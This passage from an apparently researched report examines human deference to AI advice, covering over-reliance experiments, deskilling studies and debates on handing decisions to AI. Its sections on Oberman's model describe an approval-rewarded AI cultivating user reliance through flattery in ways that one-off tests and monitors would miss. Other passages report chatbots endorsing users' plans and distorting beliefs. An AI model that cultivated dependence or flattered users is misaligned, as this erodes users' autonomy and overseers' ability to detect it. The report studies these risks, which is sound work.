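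Even the doctor who ends up at 78 percent has some talent for spotting cases the AI is likely to get wrong. Had she picked her 20 cases at random and performed at the physicians' average, the AI would have been right in about 17 and she in about 7, for a total near 74 percent. Instead she found cases in which the AI was right only half the time. Her mistake was to replace its answers with her own, which were worse, when she should have ordered another test or called a specialist.

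Reaching 91 percent is also harder than it looks, because 16 of the AI's 17 errors in the 100 cases would have to be among the 20 cases she overrode. Few doctors could manage that unless they had information the AI lacked, such as the smell of alcohol on a patient's breath.

A hospital could find out which kind of doctor it has by recording every override and comparing both diagnoses with the one that later tests confirm. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the AI's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent evaluations. If that study and others like it favoured the AI, the hospital might forbid overrides. This would protect it from the doctor who scores 78, but it would also lose one way to notice that an update had made the AI worse.

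### Why moral and political questions may differ

A biopsy can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but no comparable test can show that an AI was wrong to advise an 84-year-old to spend her last year in chemotherapy. The AI may well estimate better than her doctor how long she would live with and without treatment, but how much those extra months are worth depends on her. Official decisions often mix questions of fact and value in the same way. A housing office's software may predict accurately who is about to lose a home, but somebody also had to choose how much weight to give disability when deciding whom to help.

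Zagzebski thinks people can sensibly defer on moral questions too. Her second standard, for these questions, allows people to defer if they judge that the authority's belief would survive their own careful reflection better than a belief they worked out alone. She trusts reflective people to recognise wisdom in Socrates or the Buddha across many centuries. The standard is less reassuring when the authority is an assistant that someone talks to every day. Unlike Socrates, the assistant can adjust its arguments to keep that person coming back, and the conversations shape the reflection that person would use to check its beliefs.

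Baril doubts that deference is always the best policy here, even if the authority is wise. She suggests that part of living well is understanding one's own reasons on important moral and religious matters. Raz's condition about deciding for oneself leads to a similar conclusion for choices such as whom to marry. Moral advice from an AI can still be useful. A father who treats one daughter unfairly may need somebody to point it out, and he can then judge the argument himself instead of taking the conclusion on trust.

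In politics, it also matters who gets a say. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the quality of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority*, likewise denies that Raz's test identifies when a democracy is legitimate. Suppose a town votes narrowly to build flats on a park, and an AI has correctly predicted that most residents would be happier with the park. The losing side still has a reason to accept the vote, because they had an equal say and can campaign to change the decision. If the AI had imposed the decision to keep the park, the residents who wanted flats would have had no such reason to accept it, however good it was.

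Congress gives the Federal Reserve wide discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as compatible with freedom so long as the bank is held to a shared public understanding of its goals and the means it may use. Voters could in principle delegate to an AI on the same terms.

### The case for handing over

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to assume that handing control to AI would be bad. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be much better in all these ways, so refusing to hand it control could be "a grave mistake". He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Handing over control might even give people more effective control. For example, a voter who wants fewer floods but can't read a hydrological model could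 get more of what she wants from an AI that can.

His argument is strongest where human mistakes kill people. If fifty people a year died because officials, rather than an AI, made the choices about organ transplants, it would be hard to tell their families that the officials' autonomy mattered more.

Davidson's case depends on alignment, and he asks for strong evidence of it. But somebody has to keep collecting that evidence after the handoff, when the people who could judge it have moved to other jobs or retired. An aligned AI also has to be aligned with someone, and housing software that does what the council wants might still leave applicants as powerless as the kindly master's slave. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. He also accepts that a small elite might keep its power while most people lose theirs, though he thinks it much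 less likely that aligned AI would leave *everyone* disempowered.

The comparison with a ten-year-old is also flawed, because children grow up and good parents prepare them to take over, while adults who handed over their decisions for good would never reach that point. This objection applies only to a handoff that people can't take back. Andrea's arrangement with Bob shows that someone can give up control for a while and remain free, and a revocable handoff would secure much of what Davidson wants. But people would have to practise to stay ready to take over, perhaps on real cases that the AI would have decided better.

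Davidson also makes the strongest case he can against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies competing for customers who increasingly prefer AIs that flatter them and play down future losses. Some companies still sell truthful AI, but most people dismiss its warnings as an attack on their status and ignore rigorous studies showing that their own AIs mislead them. This is one possible answer to Shulman's objection that people with good AI would use it to reverse the damage. They might be able to reverse it but not want to hear that any damage had occurred.

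A more radical argument is that peaceful human disempowerment would be welcome even if the AIs have goals of their own. Aristocrats lost relative power in the industrial revolution, but many of them stayed comfortable and most other people gained. If AIs are sentient, an impartial observer has no obvious reason to put humans first. Humans could live on land and investments, as many retirees do. Laws could protect them from much stronger AIs, just as laws now protect each individual from the combined strength of everyone else.

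Critics reply that chimpanzees could never have drawn up a law that kept humans out of their forests. They add that human owners would gradually lose their share of the economy unless their investments grew as fast as the AIs'. The argument also depends on AIs being able to have lives worth caring about. If they can't, humans would have given up control for nobody's benefit. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that losing autonomy might be justified, not that people would keep it, so a person could accept the argument and still judge the deference path highly plausible.

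### A four-part test

To decide whether a particular case of deference is warranted, an assessor can look at four things:

- Track record. How often is the AI right on this kind of question, compared with whoever would decide otherwise? The cases where the two disagree are the most informative. A good record in diagnosis is no evidence about who should get the next liver.
- Ability to check. Can someone who depends on neither the AI nor its maker find its errors, for example by redoing a sample of cases by hand? This needn't be the person who defers. Ruth could pay an accountant once a year.
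- Ability to withdraw. Could people stop following the AI at a cost they could bear, and has anyone tried? The right to ignore each piece of advice isn't enough.
- Control of the adviser. Who can change what the AI recommends, do they have to announce it, and can the people it affects hold them to account?

The definition of warranted deference covers only the record and the ability to withdraw. Checks on the record and control of the adviser also matter, because an unchecked record may be out of date and whoever controls the adviser can quickly change its behaviour. A short trial may not reveal that an adviser would build up reliance over a longer period. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser rewarded for approval has no incentive to build up reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen.

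Deference to an AI with a poor record is unwarranted, whatever the answers to the other questions. A good record makes it reasonable to follow the AI's advice for now, but it can't make up for people being unable to stop deferring. The standard should also rise with the stakes, so a film recommendation doesn't need an audit. On moral and political questions, there is often no record that all sides would accept, so an AI can advise, but people should make the decision themselves or delegate it in a way they can revoke.

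Ruth's adviser has an excellent record, but nobody checks the adviser, and only the company controls it. She can close her account, though she would probably have to move to another AI much like it. An accountant and a better contract would fix most of this without making her pick investments herself. The housing office is worse off because its staff can neither check their software, which may be accurate, nor do without it, and an applicant the software rejects has nobody to ask why.

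## Measuring how far people follow AI

The first link in the chain, that people follow AI advice without checking it, is the easiest to test because an experimenter can decide when the AI is wrong. In the basic experiment, people answer a series of questions with an AI's advice on each, some of it deliberately wrong. The experimenter records how often they follow the right advice and how often they follow the wrong advice.

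### Why one rate isn't enough

Suppose an AI makes recommendations on 100 housing files and gets 90 right. Two caseworkers each accept 90 of its recommendations. The first reads the files and rejects the ten bad recommendations. The second rejects ten at random, so she accepts about nine of the bad ones. A manager who looks only at how often they agree with the AI sees 90 percent for both and can't tell them apart. Looking only at the bad recommendations would be just as misleading, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch all ten errors but also reject the 90 good recommendations.

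Researchers call accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting right advice *under-reliance*. Many studies have asked people how much they trust an AI instead of measuring whether they follow its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust is a poor substitute for reliance, since someone can distrust a system and still have to use it. They reviewed 22 studies that measured behaviour properly, and 20 of them tested novices, so researchers know much less about how professionals behave.

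Accuracy can mislead too. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for how often a person with an AI adviser gets a yes-or-no question right:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − W) + (1 − h) × a × R

Here h is how often the person is right alone and a is how often the AI is right. When the AI's answer contradicts hers, R is how often she switches to it if it is right, and W is how often she switches if it is wrong. The first term covers questions that both get right, the second covers bad advice she ignores, and the third covers good advice that corrects her.

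A person who is right 70 percent of the time will score 90 percent if she always follows an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, even though she catches none of its errors. If she instead rejects all of its bad advice but accepts only half of its good corrections, she scores 83.5 percent. A rise in accuracy after an employer buys an AI is therefore not evidence that anyone is checking its answers.

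In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw an AI's advice in one of four formats. They were scored on how often they followed the advice when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong. The AI was right on 75 percent of the trials, so following it every time would have scored 75 percent. Participants scored 61.8 percent with the plainest format and 66.9 percent with the richest, which added explanations and a breakdown of the advice. The score rose because participants followed the AI more often, and they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

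### How often people accept a chatbot's wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both rates with a chatbot. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, all preregistered, meaning they filed their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants answered seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say ten cents for the ball, but it costs five.

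Participants could open a chat window and ask GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as many questions as they liked, but they were free to ignore it or never open the window. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each time with a short, confident explanation.

Participants opened the AI assistant on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they accepted that answer 73.2 percent of the time across the three experiments, overruled it and got the puzzle right 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer 7.1 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call accepting the wrong answer *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. This is close to what deference means in this report.

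The 73.2 percent is a weaker measure of the damage than it seems, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved only 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered the score by about 14 percentage points, and right advice raised it by about 25. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised the average slightly, to about 51 percent. If people had followed it just as readily whatever its error rate, it would have had to be wrong on about 64 percent of the puzzles before they did better without it.

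The effect on their confidence is more worrying. People with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. The chatbot in this experiment always sounded confident, and the United Nations panel observes that users often take confident wording as a sign that a chatbot's facts are reliable.

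The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The percentages below cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chat.

| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
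| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The gap measures how well people told good advice from bad, and it was small in most groups. The negative gap under time pressure may be due to chance, since the timed and untimed groups did not differ reliably in how selective they were. Pay and feedback made a much bigger difference, raising the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 percent and slightly raising the share of right advice they followed. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. Even when people were earning money for correct answers and had just seen the chatbot make mistakes, they accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

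People who trusted AI more were the most likely to surrender. When the chatbot was wrong, someone one standard deviation above average in trust had more than four times the odds of accepting its answer rather than correcting it. The odds were less than half as high for people one standard deviation above average in how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, and just over a third as high for people one standard deviation above average on a timed reasoning test. The second experiment on its own showed a clear effect only for trust. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. About a third of the participants in the second experiment had little or no chance to surrender because they opened the chat once or not at all, and they did about as well as people who had no chatbot.

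These results all come from trick questions answered in a single sitting, with at most a little money at stake. Current chatbots rarely get such puzzles wrong unless told to, so the participants had no particular reason to expect deliberately wrong answers. Someone whose chatbot had got every sum right for a year might reasonably have accepted its answer, and Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational. Their experiments are good evidence that people often fail to notice a chatbot's mistake, but weaker evidence about how a doctor or judge would handle a decision that could end up in court.

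### Why other experiments find too much distrust

Before chatbots, psychologists worried at least as much about people ignoring good advice from machines as about people following machines too readily. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided using it afterwards, even when it did better than a human. Their finding made *algorithm aversion* a standard term. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*, in which participants preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Both findings can be right, since people may trust an algorithm until they see it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people resisted algorithms less when they kept some control over the final decision.

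Shaw and Nave's third experiment tests the 2015 finding, because its feedback showed people the chatbot's mistakes as they happened. People became more selective about which advice they followed, whereas aversion would have led them to follow less of the right advice as well as the wrong advice.

Berger and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that people follow AI too little. They pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, who judged things like skin lesions, colonoscopy images, deepfake videos and whether an offender would be arrested again. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. People switched only 34 percent of the time when the AI correctly contradicted their answer, and kept their answer 80 percent of the time when they were right and the AI contradicted them.

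In every 100 decisions, the AI was right and the person wrong about 21 times, and people failed to correct themselves in about 14 of those. The AI was wrong and the person right about 13 times, and it misled them in fewer than three of those. By these averages, people would have been right about 69 percent of the time alone, about 74 percent with the AI's advice, and 77 percent if they had always followed it.

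People were about equally bad at telling good advice from bad in the datasets and in Shaw and Nave's experiments. They followed good advice more often than bad, by 14 percentage points in the datasets and 13 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The results seem contradictory because people differed in how readily they followed the AI at all. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which the person had disagreed with the AI, while Shaw and Nave also counted people who would have made the same mistake alone.

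The results probably differ because Berger and colleagues measured whether people gave up an answer they had already reached, while someone with a chatbot can ask it before she has thought about the question and so has no answer of her own to defend. The two bodies of evidence differ in too many other ways to prove this. For example, many of the datasets used specialised systems with no great reputation, and some of the participants were trained doctors. But if this explanation is right, the housing caseworker made a bigger change than she realised when she started looking at the recommendation before reading the file.

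Employees choosing pension investments also held on to part of their first answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Koreans with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either a cautious or a risky AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choices. Of the participants, 81 percent did so, nearly all of them moving towards the advice, but on average only about halfway. On a scale where the cautious portfolio is 0 and the risky one is 1, people who saw the risky portfolio ended up 0.37 higher than people who saw the cautious one. A written explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

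The advice changed how much risk people took without detectably improving the return they could expect for that risk, though hardly anyone would say that people who moved halfway toward the advice had surrendered the decision. If millions of savers used the same adviser, its maker could shift a great deal of money by changing the recommendation, and most of the savers would still think they had made up their own minds.

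A person's disagreement with an AI protects them less when other AIs agree with it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from it, and it misled them on only 1.7 percent of the questions they had first answered correctly. That second figure rose above 10 percent when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Asking another chatbot for a second opinion could therefore do harm if both tend to make the same mistakes.

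### Whether people act on the advice

Accepting a chatbot's answer to a puzzle is easier than changing jobs on its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether people act on personal advice, run by the UK's AI Security Institute with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of the participants who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75 percent later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was still 60 percent for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Following the advice didn't improve their well-being.

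These numbers are striking, but they are self-reported, and some people may have already been planning to do what they were advised to do. As with the manager who counts agreements, nobody knows how much of the advice was bad or whether people were more likely to ignore bad advice.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Contrary to the preference for human experts that the Government Office for Science reported, participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40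 after talking to nobody, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

People can evidently admire an adviser without acting differently, but the AI may also have given them little to defer to. It endorsed what people were planning in 87 percent of the conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and it almost never challenged them. When the researchers put the donation question to the same model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of about £37, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested. An AI that adapts to its users in this way won't push them far from their plans, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people would respond to one that did. The data were also compatible with a modest effect, since the statistical evidence that talking to the AI made no difference, compared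 with talking to nobody, was weak.

### Deference in real conversations

Experiments use questions that researchers choose, but Sharma and colleagues studied what people themselves chose to ask Claude in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude models screened the conversations, then rated the possibly relevant ones for three kinds of potential distortion, which match the beliefs, value judgments and actions in the researchers' definition of disempowerment. The AI might confirm someone's false belief that the government is stalking her (*reality distortion*), decide for her whether her boyfriend is a bad person (*value judgment distortion*), or write the breakup message that she sends (*action distortion*).

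Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. A chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion daily at that rate. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

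These figures measure only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript usually doesn't show what someone really values or what she did after closing the window. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her illness. The doctor could disempower her, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor uses that control. The figures also don't measure how many people defer to Claude, since deference alone doesn't count as disempowerment by their definition. Someone who accepts ten correct answers about her tax return without checking any of them is deferring, but she wouldn't be counted.

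Shaw and Nave's 73 percent and Sharma and colleagues' "fewer than 1 in 1,000" can both be true because they have different denominators. The first covers only occasions when people asked the chatbot and it was wrong, while the second covers all conversations, including hundreds of thousands of harmless ones about code.

Some conversations showed signs that harm had followed. In about 48 of every 100,000, people seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, and in about 18 they seemed to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to complain that "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, since few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret listening to it. These cases are relevant to the deference path because the users had asked for this kind of help. They said things like "tell me what to do" and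 rarely pushed back on the answer.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unknown. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for that to be the whole explanation. It also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward topics such as relationships can't fully explain it either. People may have become more comfortable asking for advice. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have stopped submitting complaints about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones.

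Users gave above-average approval to conversations that the researchers flagged as having moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. Approval dropped below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values or made a judgment that wasn't theirs. It stayed high when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that judged its chatbot by customer satisfaction would miss those people.

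That could be dangerous if the company also trained its chatbot on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a model that scores Claude's answers during training, using 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over someone's judgment. Picking the highest-scoring answers did little to raise or lower the share that were disempowering.

The study covers one company's chatbot, and two of its four authors work for that company. An AI rated the conversations, although over 95 percent of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person for a year and see whether she stopped checking.

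### What changes as AI improves

Suppose someone takes 1,000 decisions to an AI that is wrong half the time. If she follows 73.2 percent of its bad advice, she makes 366 errors as a result. If the AI is wrong only 5 percent of the time and she follows the same share of its bad advice, she makes 37. Even if she never checked its advice, she would make at most 50. A more accurate AI therefore greatly reduces her errors when the number of decisions is fixed. That gain disappears if she starts taking it ten times as many decisions, adding ones she used to get right alone, because 10,000 decisions at the lower error rate bring the total back to 366.

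A better AI also gives people fewer occasions to learn that they should check it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people saw feedback on every puzzle while the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Over seven puzzles, the chance of never getting a wrong answer is less than 1 percent. With a chatbot that is wrong 5 percent of the time, the chance is about 70 percent, so most people would finish the experiment thinking that it never made mistakes.

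The 73.2 percent may therefore be too low for the AI systems that people use now. Measuring the real figure requires a much larger study, because an AI that errs on one question in 20 has to answer ten times as many questions as Shaw and Nave's chatbot to produce the same number of errors. The rarity of errors also affects people at work. If a caseworker's software gets one file in 200 wrong, she could carefully check 100 files and still have a 61 percent chance of finding no errors. She could reasonably decide to spend her time on other work.

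## Testing whether reliance grows and skills fade

The second link combines two claims, that people follow AI on a growing share of their decisions and that they lose the abilities they would need to check the AI or do without it. Either can happen without the other. A caseworker might accept every AI recommendation at work but keep her skill by assessing old files herself, and a surgeon who moves into management loses skill without any AI. Researchers have run many experiments on skills. There is less data on whether reliance grows, but Oberman's model makes that claim precise.

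### How reliance could build up

In Oberman's equation for reliance, a person loses a fraction δ of her habit of following advice in each round and starts following advice on a fraction η of the decisions she still makes herself. Reliance therefore grows more slowly as it rises.

Suppose η is 0.05, δ is 0.01, and she starts at zero. After 12 rounds, or about three months if she asks for advice once a week, she follows the advice about 44 percent of the time. Reliance settles at η/(η + δ), or 83 percent, where each round's gain equals its loss. If the advice stops building reliance, the habit takes much longer to fade, with half of it remaining after about 69 rounds, or a year and four months. With a δ of 0.05 instead, reliance would settle at 50 percent, and its halving time would be about 14 rounds.

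These values are invented, and the outcome depends heavily on them. For reliance to settle at 95 percent, the advice would have to build the habit 19 times as strongly as the habit fades, so the model doesn't imply that everyone ends up following AI on everything. Oberman calls the equation "deliberately a caricature", chosen because it is simple enough to support proofs. To find out where real people settle, researchers could plant errors in the advice month after month, then take the AI away for a while and measure how much of the habit remains.

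### Why an adviser might cultivate reliance

The more original part of the model concerns an AI rewarded by the user's approval in each round. The AI can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance by flattering or engaging the user. The less useful answer gets somewhat less approval now. But Oberman assumes that people who already rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, so the added reliance slightly raises approval in every later round. This assumption fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave above-average approval to potentially disempowering conversations.

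Whether cultivating reliance increases total reward depends on how long the relationship lasts and how heavily later rounds are weighted. In Oberman's example, an answer that cultivates reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, which then adds 0.01 units in each later round. Each round counts 5 percent less than the one before. At the start of a 15-round session, such an answer gains 0.097 units from later rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session it gains 0.102, so cultivating reliance increases total reward.

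If the relationship had no end and the habit never faded, the same AI would cultivate the habit until the user followed it about 47 percent of the time. If each round counted only 1 percent less than the one before, it would continue to about 90 percent. Training rewards approval in both cases, and only the weight on future rounds differs.

This is a problem for anyone who tests an AI only once, before release, because users don't yet rely on it and no single answer does much harm. An answer can build reliance while recommending what the user would have done anyway, so a monitor that looks for bad advice would miss the effect. Oberman proves that a check of the starting level of reliance can't give a useful limit on the eventual loss unless it accounts for the time horizon of the AI's reward. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control users can lose from any point onwards, but it may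 leave the incentive to cultivate reliance in place. Resetting the relationship often enough removes that incentive, though reliance may still climb within a session. Neither measure undoes what users have already done on bad advice.

The reset may also work less well in life than in the model, where it returns the person's reliance to its starting level. Wiping an assistant's memory wouldn't do that by itself. For example, a driver would still follow her navigation app after its record of her journeys was deleted.

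The model makes other simplifications that matter. It has one number for reliance, though someone may trust an AI completely on tax and not at all on marriage. Advice can build the habit or let it fade at a fixed rate, but a serious mistake can't end it suddenly. The person's wants never change, and her ability to decide alone stays the same however long she goes without using it.

Oberman acknowledges that last omission, and notes that neither a cap nor a reset would restore a skill lost through disuse. The omission probably makes the model too optimistic. Someone who has forgotten how to assess a claim can't easily drop the habit of asking AI, so δ should shrink as her skill does. A fall in δ from 0.05 to 0.01 moves the settling point from 50 to 83 percent.

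### Signs that people rely on AI more

Some of the better evidence that reliance is growing comes from a failed experiment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared how fast experienced programmers worked with and without AI in the first half of 2025, and found that AI slowed them down by 20 percent. It began a new experiment with a larger group in August 2025, but significantly more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the people who remained gave an unreliable picture of AI's effect.

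This shows that some programmers had become unwilling to give up AI, even for a study. They may still have been checking its work, and they may still have been able to program without it.

People also use AI more when it costs less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that participants in a logic-puzzle experiment asked a simulated assistant for help more often when each request was cheaper. Real AI has been getting cheaper quickly, so reliance could keep growing even if no company trained a chatbot to encourage it.

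### Whether experienced people lose their skills

In late 2021, four colonoscopy centres in Poland began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. They used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, before and after the centres introduced the system.

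The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 procedures they did without AI. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The second group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so the detection rate should, if anything, have risen.

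But the centres' workload also grew. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they inspect the bowel, so it can't show whether they were hurrying. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly allocated to a procedure without AI.

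Several of the detailed results fit badly with a general loss of skill:

- The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before.
- With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures, which is lower than the 28.4 percent they had managed before they had any AI. That difference could be chance, but different patients or a busier schedule would lower both figures.
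- The five women among the doctors dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The fourteen men went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance.
- The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell furthest. Unusually high results tend to come down when somebody measures again, and Budzyń and colleagues say this may explain part of the drop.

Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully when the boxes are absent. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a habit of looking less carefully should be easier to correct than a lost ability to recognise what is on the screen.

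Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. It counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients.

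| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On days without AI, in the three months after getting it | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without AI, over three years | Did not decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | After giving up AI | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | After giving up AI | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

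Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would explain the Norwegian result but not the Japanese one, because the Japanese doctors kept switching between rooms with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it.

Neither study rules out deskilling. The Japanese doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, hiding a loss of skill. In Norway, AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a drop of about five percentage points among those doctors. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team write that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, patients and method to settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*,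 a broader review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

Months may be too short a period to study. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software, though not AI, for more than ten years. By the time they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. Their situation is closer to the housing office's than a colonoscopy centre's is, because the accountants had stopped doing the tasks themselves, while the Polish doctors still did a large share of their procedures unaided.

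### Whether beginners fail to learn

A caseworker who joins the housing office after the software arrives has no skill to lose. She risks *never-skilling*, which is failing to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught her. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the term to Berzin and Topol. The evidence for never-skilling is much stronger than for deskilling, partly because experimenters can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

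Bastani and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment with high-school students practising mathematics. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher in practice than classmates without AI, but 17 percent lower in a later exam where nobody could use AI. If the classmates had averaged 60 marks in the exam, the GPT-4 students would have averaged about 50. A third group used a version of the AI that gave hints instead of answers, and did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

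Adults show a similar effect within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment in which people worked through a series of fraction problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the AI solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others. In the AI group, 61 percent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent.

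The comparison between answers and hints is weaker than it looks, because people chose how to use the AI. The two groups had done about equally well on a short test at the start, but people who want answers may also be about to lose interest. Nobody earned anything for a correct solution. An earlier version of the experiment produced a much wider gap, 57 percent against 74, but Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants who had AI.

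A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions, but the participants had missed a few minutes of practice and may have got used to instant answers. Liu and colleagues think the second effect is more serious, because people who give up sooner learn less of everything. In their first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for the others. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and could have been chance.

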